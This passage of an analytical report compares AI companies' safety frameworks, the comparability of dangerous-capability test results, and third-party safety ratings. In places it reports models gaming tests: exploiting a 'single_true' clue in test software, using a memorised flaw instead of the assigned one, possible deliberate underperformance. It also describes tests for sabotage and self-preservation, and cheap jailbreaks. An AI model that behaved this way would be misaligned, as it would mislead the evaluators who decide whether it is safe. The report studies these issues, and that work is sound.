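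Anthropic also has two commitments that can raise its standards. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither commitment applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

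### How one company's terms change

Comparing a company's current safety claims with its earlier ones can be just as difficult. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, an AI Safety Level (ASL) could describe either a model or the safeguards around it, but from October 2024 it described only the safeguards. In May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were a likelier route to a biological attack. This reasoning is plausible, but ASL-3 security required protection against fewer threats in June 2025 than it had in April.

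Version 3.0, of February 2026, made a larger change by dropping the pause commitment and turning Anthropic's strongest security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic now recommends that companies whose models reach the threshold for automated research protect them even against well-resourced attackers, while its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security. A reader who mistakes the recommendation for a promise will think Anthropic has committed to much more than it has.

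OpenAI's 2025 revision removed the "low" and "medium" ratings, which the company said had played no practical part in its work. METR records that OpenAI had rated its o1-preview model medium for biological risk, a rating with no direct equivalent on the current scale. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons to the list of dangers under study and added its rule on competitors. Before the revision, it tested safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. This change may well have improved its reviews, but it also makes results from before and after the revision harder to compare.

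Revisions can strengthen a framework too. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added its lower thresholds and recommended better protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the recommendation as a commitment to a higher security standard. The commitment is weaker than that, because Google DeepMind may accept less security if that matches what others apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

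### Why companies rewrite their commitments

Companies have a good argument for changing thresholds that turn out to be badly designed, because keeping them for consistency could waste effort on the wrong danger. Anthropic's first policy tied stronger safeguards to a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. The company later decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, didn't justify those safeguards. It has also revised its threshold for automated research several times and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

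The other defence is that some measures work only if everyone adopts them. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Google DeepMind makes a similar point about its strictest security level, which it says the whole field must adopt.

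The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called the weakened pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and said that weakening them had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Institute wants Anthropic to reverse its change and replace verbal thresholds with numerical ones. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause only if their competitors stopped too, the Institute notes, and none has offered to stop first.

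The companies argue that thresholds are ambiguous and that collective action is needed. Ambiguity is a reason to write better thresholds, but not to drop the promise to pause when a model crosses them. The need for collective action is a stronger reason to make a pause conditional, at least if rivals really would carry on, but it doesn't justify leaving terms undefined. OpenAI defined "severe harm" with figures without waiting for its competitors, and Google DeepMind could do the same without delaying any releases.

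## Why published test results are hard to compare

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a single threshold for biological weapons, their published scores wouldn't necessarily show whose model was closer to it, because a score depends on how the testers ran the test as well as on the model. To compare two scores, a reader needs to know which questions the testers asked, which version of the model they used, and whether its safeguards were on. The model's tools, time and number of tries also matter, as does elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most the model could do. The reader also needs to know how the testers marked the answers, how well human experts did, and what result would have changed the company's decision.

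### How repeated tries change a score

Suppose a company gives a model 50 hacking tasks and one try at each. The model solves 15 of them, or 30%. The company's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 50%, so the model is below the threshold.

A second company gives the same model the same tasks but allows ten tries, and counts a task as solved if any try works. If each try has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of solving a task at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, which puts the model far above the threshold. Both companies have reported honestly, but a reader who sees only "30%" and "97%" would think they had tested very different models.

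The 97% depends on every task being equally hard. If the model could always solve 15 of the tasks and never solve the other 35, ten tries would still give 30%. Real tests usually fall between these extremes. SRE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can figure out how a program works without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first try and 68.7% within four tries. If the tasks had been equally hard and the tries independent, the four-try score would have been about 96%. So readers need the results for each task to convert one company's single-try score into a four-try score they can compare with another company's.

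The same test runs can also produce very different scores, depending on how success is counted. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long hacking scenarios, and OpenAI reports that the model solved nine of them at least once but had an average success rate of 59%.

Depending on the danger, a model's success on the first try may matter more or less than its success within many tries. A hacker can rerun a model and see almost at once whether the attack worked, so success within many tries is a reasonable measure. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might need weeks to discover that an answer was wrong, so success on the first try matters more.

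Chance also affects the result. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of the tasks the company cares about, 15 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44% for the model's true success rate. A rival's model that solved 20 of the 50 might be no better. With the same 30% success rate on 322 tasks, the number of questions in a virology test that OpenAI uses, the interval would shrink to roughly 25% to 35%.

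### The same test under different conditions

Two companies can use a test with the same name but give their models different tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In spring 2025 OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the single-answer version may have been too easy to show the improvement.

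A model may also have seen the answers in training. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had partly memorised it. In one case included in that score, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to take control of the program. On OpenAI's replacement test of more recent flaws, Astra scored 39%, according to noze. Memorised answers probably explain some of the gap, but the newer flaws may be harder. The older score also pools five attempts at each flaw, which could account for part of the difference.

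Readers also have to check which version of a model a score describes. Anthropic sells one model under two names, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A test of Mythos shows what a thief or a dishonest customer might get from the model, and a test of Fable shows what an ordinary user can get. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, since safeguards can fail. It found that OpenAI had done this for o1 but had been less open about o3.

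Refusals cause a related problem, because testers have to decide how to score a question the model won't answer. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. The model got 38 right, and on another 16 it refused or gave a deliberately limited answer. Its score is 63% if those 16 count as wrong and 86% if they are excluded, so the scoring method determines whether it exceeds OpenAI's threshold of 80%.

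| How the testers treat the 16 unanswered questions | Score | Compared with the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 of 60, or 63% | Below |
| Leave them out | 38 of 44, or 86% | Above |
| Count them as right | 54 of 60, or 90% | Above |

OpenAI publishes the first and third scores and uses the third as a cautious upper estimate. SecureBio leaves refusals out when it tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI treated Astra as High risk in biology partly because the model passed three of four thresholds. It would have passed two without OpenAI's adjustment.

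Companies also sometimes change how they mark public tests. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find security flaws. OpenAI decided that the public marking software wasn't reliable for checking whether the model had found the right flaw, so it had a second AI agent check the answers instead. That method may be better, but OpenAI's scores can't be compared with those of a rival that uses the public software.

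Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the tools and time a model is given. OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break out of a hardened browser, while Irregular saw no successful attack on any fully hardened target. Both results can be right. Irregular worked without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and as many as 64 subagents, helper agents that work in parallel. Astra's first success took 29 hours, so OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had set a 24-hour limit. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. OpenAI withholds the names of the products, so readers can't tell whether the two teams attacked the same ones.

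A comparison with "human experts" depends on which expert score the company uses. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited for its harder virology test scored 22.1% on average, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI rounds the second figure to 31% and uses it as its threshold, so a model that scored 27% would beat the average expert but fall below the threshold. Astra's score of 56%, before any adjustment for refusals, is above both.

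### What three companies reported about biology

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard list of the facts a model report should give about a test. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the test's relevance to a real threat, its construction and marking, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and the company's interpretation. STREAM applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not to trials with human volunteers or attacks by red teams. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a way to report AI evaluations more generally.

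Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the three were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report fully met, partly met or failed each criterion. All three researchers then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object before finishing the assessment.

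The table shows their findings on several of the facts a reader would need. The first three rows cover the virology test, which all three companies used in some form.

| Fact | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the virology test | One correct answer | Every correct answer | One correct answer |
| Human experts' score | Given | Given | Not given |
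| Labelled margin of error | Not given | Not given | Given |
| Example question from any biological or chemical test | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Full details of elicitation | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Thresholds used internally | A threshold for each test, but not how they combine | Not given |

No company was best on every criterion. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion would have at least partly met 16 of 23, 8 of them fully. All three reports omitted the other 7.

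Google DeepMind published no human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether the improvement was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so the scores on that test are not directly comparable.

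The study's three researchers had all helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, and they accept that other people might score the reports differently. A high score also shows only that a company described its test well, so a company could meet every criterion even if its test was far too easy.

A second review of the same reports shows how much judgement is involved in assessing them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers seven companies and describes the detail on biology and chemistry as high for Claude Opus 4 and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Institute found no such tests for DeepSeek's R1. For Gemini, it lists comparisons with other AI models "(& human)", but Reed and colleagues found no human comparison on the chemical and biological benchmarks. The Institute may have counted evidence from elsewhere or used a looser standard.

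*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Stanford's yearly scores, found similar gaps in a wider study of 13 companies. Most flagship models had gone through many tests, but the companies often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of any score comes from memorized answers.

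### What newer reports add

OpenAI's September 2026 report on Astra fills several of the gaps in the o3 report. It describes each of the four tests behind the High rating and gives the number of questions, the source of the threshold, and the score before and after adjusting for refusals. OpenAI now uses SecureBio's harder version of the virology test. It warns that scores from its earlier reports generally aren't comparable with the new ones, and that even the figures it reprints for older models may come from later versions of those models.

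The report also gives a threshold for each test of Critical biological ability. In one test, Astra studied 5,000 examples and then had to predict how well 1,100 altered virus shells would package genetic material. It scored 0.528 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking. OpenAI's threshold was 0.600, which the company calls preliminary and says is based on expert guidance. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four current tests, so OpenAI concluded that it wasn't Critical in biology. The report doesn't say what OpenAI would have concluded if Astra had reached the threshold on one or two of them.

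Google has also expanded its reporting. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation and on independent testing of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another section covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that doesn't, so two scores may not be comparable even if the testers used identical questions and tools.

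Anthropic and OpenAI now test partly for different things. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds use known chemical or biological weapons. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's assessment therefore focuses on whether the model can replace or greatly accelerate expert researchers. One of Anthropic's newer tests involves designing RNA sequences. OpenAI still reports four tests of whether its models can help novices, and its tests of advanced ability use other problems, such as predicting which animal cells a bat coronavirus can enter. Even full disclosure of how both companies ran these tests would not give readers a common score to compare.

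### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Testers can avoid these problems by running the same test on several companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, each running its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published their findings simultaneously in August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the tests used simulated situations to look for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage and self-preservation.

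Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, in some cases giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic's models were more cautious but often sycophantic, and they sometimes went along with a user's delusions.

Sharing tests removed some of the usual explanations for a difference in scores. If OpenAI gave o3 and Claude Opus 4 the same questions and marked their answers the same way, a difference in their scores could not be due to one company having written an easier test. Each company could also look for problems that the other might not have thought to test for.

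A company's test results may favour its own models. Its staff know those models best and may find it easier to bring out their full abilities. The company may also have used its own tests to find and fix faults in earlier models, which would give its newer ones an advantage on those tests. Running both companies' tests on every model helps reveal such a bias, but it leaves two sets of results with no obvious way to combine them.

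Even within the joint exercise, how safe a model appeared depended on what was tested. Techzine lists o4-mini among the models more willing to help with misuse, while ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) lists it among those that resisted jailbreaks. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a model can resist elaborate tricks and still agree to a straightforward harmful request.

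The results also can't show which model was closer to a capability threshold. OpenAI was "primarily interested in understanding model propensities for harmful action", or what models tend to do, while most thresholds concern the most a model can do. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that the companies gave each other special access with relaxed filters. The results therefore describe the models better than they describe the products people were using.

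Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, and the two companies don't appear to have published a second round. Outside testers now make similar comparisons. SecureBio gives its tests to many models, so it could report that Astra's score of 57.8% on the virology test was the highest it had seen. It can also compare safeguards this way. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological requests and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best models on that test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk requests, using both the model's own refusals and filters around it.

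### What companies can safely leave out

Companies have security reasons to withhold some test questions and details of safeguards. Publishing a difficult question about making a virus more dangerous, along with its answer, could help someone do it. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because many users might not yet have installed a fix. Publishing a test can also ruin it, since later models may learn the answers in training.

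Reed and colleagues suggest ways to publish more without running these risks. A company can print one example question and remove the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. It can also give the full details of its elicitation to an independent third party, who then confirms publicly that the company followed good practice. STREAM counts a detail withheld for security reasons as reported if a third party has vouched for it in this way.

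Private disclosure to evaluators is a good way to handle the most sensitive details, and several companies already share information with government AI institutes. It helps less with comparisons, because readers told only that OpenAI and Anthropic had each tested their models properly would not know whose model was given more time or better tools. To compare them, the same evaluator would have to see both companies' methods and be free to publish the differences.

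A company can safely report the number of tries, the margin of error, the experts' average score and whether the filters were on. It is harder to say which results would have changed its decision, because companies often weigh several kinds of evidence together and may not have a fixed rule. Reed and colleagues therefore ask companies only to announce an indicative set of these results in advance, which they could later revise with an explanation.

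Some published details help other companies as well as readers. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some unfinished versions of its model had worked out that exactly one would, because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI published the flaw and retired the test, so any company with a similar test can check its own software for similar clues.

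## Why ratings of AI companies disagree

Few people have time to compare several companies' frameworks and model reports, so some organisations read them and publish ratings. But the ratings don't always agree. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's index put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave its highest score by far to IBM, which neither of the others rated.

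| Company | SaferAI's study of frameworks (0–100%) | Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 (0–4.3) | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | Middle group (as Google) |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | Middle group |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | 0.47 | Middle group |
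| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | Bottom group |
| G42 | 24% | Not rated | Not rated |
| IBM | Not rated | Not rated | 95 |

The middle group in the transparency index averaged 36 and the bottom group 15.

### How documents become scores

For SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework gets one of seven marks, from 0% if it doesn't mention the subject to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

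- risk identification, or how the company finds out what could go wrong;
- risk analysis, or how much risk it will accept and how it would notice a breach;
- risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring;
- risk governance, or who decides and who checks.

Google DeepMind's score for risk identification shows how the arithmetic works. It was the only company to cover all four dangers SaferAI looks for (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control), which earned it 75% for coverage. It got 10% for justifying what it left out, and these two marks average 42.5%. It got 0% for looking for unknown risks and 13% for working out how known risks could lead to harm. SaferAI weights these three parts at 40%, 20% and 40%:

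0.4 × 42.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 13 = 22.2

That rounds to 22%. Because the area counts for a quarter of the total, Google DeepMind's 75% for coverage added less than four points to its overall score.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The scores are also low because SaferAI uses a demanding standard, which it calls aspirational. In an earlier rating, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies with 42 policies from a British government document and found that none met more than 82% of them. That upper limit is more than twice Anthropic's 34%, but the two ratings use different lists, so comparing them can't show whether any company improved or got worse.

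The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgement. Its Summer 2026 index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance and information sharing. Staff collect evidence from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey. Seven experts, most of them professors, then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, averages the grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

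Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. As a result, nobody outside the Institute can recalculate the index's scores with different weights, although anyone can do this with SaferAI's scores.

The index's numerical scores are safer to cite than its letter grades. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is listed as a C in the table of results but a C+ in the text. The table seems to round down, since a C+ is worth 2.3. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 and a C+, so a drop of 0.03 changed the letter grade in the table.

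Such a small drop may mean little. Suppose four reviewers graded each of the six domains. If one reviewer lowered one grade from B- (2.7) to C (2.0), the overall score would fall by 0.7 ÷ (4 × 6), or 0.029. Between the two editions, the Institute also added a reviewer to the panel and two indicators to the domain on current harms.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, with one point for each "yes." The questions cover topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model. The index measures openness, so a company can earn a point for disclosing its risk thresholds even if they are much too high.

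For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues had two researchers answer every question separately for each of 13 companies. The two researchers gave the same answer 89.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most answers were "no". Two people who each said "yes" at random 31% of the time, roughly the average score at that stage, would agree on about 57% of answers. The researchers discussed the 138 answers they disagreed on, about 11 per company, until they agreed.

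They then sent the companies their draft scores and invited replies. After the companies replied, the average score rose by 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Most of the increase came from companies clarifying, correcting or adding to what they had disclosed, so a company's score depends partly on whether its staff take the time to answer.

### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that they moved perfectly together. The researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories and divided the disagreement among three causes:

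| Cause | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: agencies rate different things | One counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Measurement: agencies judge the same thing by different evidence | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Weights: agencies differ on how much each thing matters | One cares more about lobbying than labour practices | 6% |

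SaferAI's and the Future of Life Institute's scores have a correlation of about 0.87 for the five companies that both rated. The agreement looks closer than among the sustainability ratings, but five companies are too few to conclude much. The two ratings also aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in the part of its rating that covers safety frameworks.

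The index and SaferAI disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta mostly because the index covers more domains. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69 in the index, which averages scores from six domains, so its total lead across them is about 4.1. SaferAI rates only one of those domains, safety frameworks. In that domain, the index gave Google DeepMind a C (at least 2.0 but below 2.3) and Meta a C- (at least 1.7 but below 2.0), so Google DeepMind's lead there is less than 0.6. At least 85% of its total lead therefore comes from domains that SaferAI didn't rate, such as information sharing, where Google DeepMind got a B- and Meta a D+.

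AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman and last updated in September 2025, also covers more than frameworks. It rated companies' work on preventing extreme risks, scoring Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Stelling and colleagues say their own results differ because they focused narrowly on frameworks, while other assessments also count things like safety research and model cards.

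Deciding what to rate also involves judging what a responsible company should do. The Institute's index covers military use of AI and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who thinks superintelligence development should go ahead, or that democracies need military AI, might accept every fact in the index and still reject part of the score.

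### Different readings of the same framework

Differences in scope can't explain why the Institute's panel preferred Google DeepMind even on safety frameworks. The raters may have read different versions of those frameworks. SaferAI scored version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The Summer 2026 panel looked at evidence up to June 2026, by which time Google DeepMind had released version 3.1 and Meta had published a fuller framework.

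But the panel already rated Google DeepMind's framework above Meta's in December 2025, before version 3.1. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute gave them a C+ and a D+, respectively. The gap was wider then than in the Summer 2026 index, so the newer versions can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

Differences in what the raters measure explain the disagreement better. SaferAI mostly checks whether a framework makes commitments and how firm they are. Meta scored well because it described specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe and made detailed promises about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Institute's reviewers also liked Meta's account of how catastrophes could happen, but they considered its coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They gave Google DeepMind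 credit for matching dangers to security levels developed by RAND, a research organisation.

Even with detailed criteria, scorers have to use judgement. One of SaferAI's criteria, worth 5% of the total, requires a company to justify leaving out any of the main dangers. A company can also meet it by leaving none out and breaking loss of control down into more specific risks. Stelling and colleagues credited Google DeepMind elsewhere with doing both, but gave it only 10% on this criterion. A more generous scorer might have given it 50%, which would have raised its overall score by two points and put it ahead of Meta.

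A rater's general opinion of a company may also affect how they read its documents. Berg and colleagues found that sustainability rating agencies with a good overall opinion of a company tended to rate it better in particular categories. On the Institute's panel, for example, a reviewer who admires Google DeepMind's safety research could read its framework more charitably. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI ratings.

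### When the weights decide the ranking

Weights caused only 6% of the disagreement among sustainability ratings, but they can matter a lot when two companies are close. SaferAI's scores for Meta and Google DeepMind show this:

| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23 | 22 |
| Risk analysis | 27 | 21 |
| Risk treatment | 20 | 27 |
| Risk governance | 15 | 12 |
| Average with equal weights | 21.25 | 20.5 |
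| Average with risk treatment counted twice | 21.0 | 21.8 |

Counting risk treatment twice puts Google DeepMind ahead. The two companies already tie when risk treatment gets about 32% of the weight instead of 25% and the other areas share the rest equally. A reader could reasonably give risk treatment more weight, because safeguards reduce risk more directly than a good description of the risk does. SaferAI's equal weights are also reasonable, and they are simple.

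First place also depends on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, but if risk identification counts twice, OpenAI leads 33.0 to 32.6.

Some of the results hold however the four areas are weighted. OpenAI, for example, scored higher than Google DeepMind in all four. Meta scored higher than Anthropic only in risk analysis. If the other three areas shared the remaining weight equally, risk analysis would need more than three-quarters of the total weight to put Meta ahead. Readers can therefore rely on the large gaps in SaferAI's table much more than on the small ones, at least as a description of what the frameworks say.

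### Did companies become less open in 2025?

Two editions of the same rating can also disagree. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reported that transparency had declined.

But of the 100 indicators Wan and colleagues used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were modified and only 9 stayed the same. Many also became harder to meet. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for an incomplete description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

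The index also covered different companies, and fewer of them agreed to report on themselves. The researchers searched for information on six that didn't, and had an AI agent do the same search as a check. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the researchers on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found more on 8. The researchers combined both sets of findings but may still have missed information that a company's own staff would have pointed out.

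Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Among companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14 and Amazon 2. Harder questions alone would not explain why some lost so much more than others.

The average still can't show how much of the fall came from companies and how much from the new questions. Scores on the nine unchanged indicators would be a fairer comparison, though one or two answers could change the result with so few questions. The researchers had good reason to revise the index, because companies could earn points on the old questions with nearly useless answers. They could have made the change easier to interpret by also scoring a few companies on the old questions.

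### The penalty for candour

Raters can criticise a company for a weakness it discloses but may miss the same weakness in a rival that stays silent. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external evaluations related to internal deployment. It admitted that outsiders had finished testing a model only after broad internal use. The Institute urged only OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment earlier, although some of the other eight companies may have done the same or worse.

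Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat a lack of reported incidents. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Some reviewers concluded that there was little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of incidents. A company may have no reported cases because it treats staff well or because staff are afraid to complain.

Companies that disclose almost nothing still do badly overall. DeepSeek and Mistral came last in the index, and reviewers credited Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The penalty is more likely to affect a fairly open company that is deciding whether to publish another unwelcome fact. Raters could reduce it by scoring the disclosure separately from the problem. The transparency index does something similar when it gives a point to a company that admits it lacks certain information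 and names the supplier that has it.

### Credit for good paperwork

Ratings based on documents can also give companies credit for promises that are easy to make. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitment to report publicly on risks, although xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Stelling and colleagues mention this lapse, but they rate each framework as written. Their method also can't detect a badly designed process. A company could get good marks for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who don't know enough to find problems.

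A company outside the five with the most capable models got the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for board oversight, the same as OpenAI. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for its commitment to external audits and came third overall. These frameworks show that stronger promises are possible, but a company with a less capable model may find it easy to promise a strict review because it doesn't expect to need one soon. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework.

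News coverage can present a rating of companies' documents as a finding about their behaviour. SaferAI first released ratings on these criteria in July 2025. The ratings support only the conclusion that the companies' published commitments are weak, but Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) presented them as a judgement of the companies' practices. The Future of Life Institute uses more kinds of evidence, but it assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, and it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this.

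Some newer ratings avoid the problem by testing the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, even though Google DeepMind scored about three times as high as xAI in the Institute's index. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another rating based on testing, which found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents.

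Good paperwork helps a company less on a test like FAR.AI's, but the test covers only part of a safety review. It can't show whether anyone inside the company could have stopped the release, or what happens when employees use a model without its public safeguards. A company could therefore do well on the test despite poor governance.

### What ratings do well

Ratings are most useful for finding weaknesses that nearly all companies share, because disputes about weights and close judgements matter less there. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Stelling and colleagues also found a median score of only 6% for concrete plans to prevent loss of control. A much more lenient scorer would probably still find the same gaps.

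A rating can also show when a company weakens its promises, if the rater keeps the method fixed. SaferAI lowered some of xAI's scores when the company changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. It lowered some of Google DeepMind's scores when the company removed the mention of doubling the pace of progress from its threshold for automated research, which then referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress. SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 marks, so readers can check whether they agree.

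Ratings sometimes get companies to publish more. Wan and colleagues report that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the 2024 transparency index. Ratings have this effect only if companies care about their scores, and participation fell the following year, which suggests that some stopped caring.

Ratings also depend on when the rater collected its evidence. In early December, the Institute's latest index was still the Summer 2026 edition. Its evidence ends on 3 June, so the scores don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face in July or OpenAI's release of Astra in September. SaferAI's study scored the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pause commitment, although SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

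A company's score on a single criterion is often more useful than its total score. A bank choosing an AI supplier might care most about whether outsiders check that the supplier follows its own rules. On that criterion, SaferAI gave G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, and Google DeepMind and Meta 10% each. The bank could then read the passages those scores are based on and ask each supplier for its latest audit.

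## What laws and common reporting forms standardise

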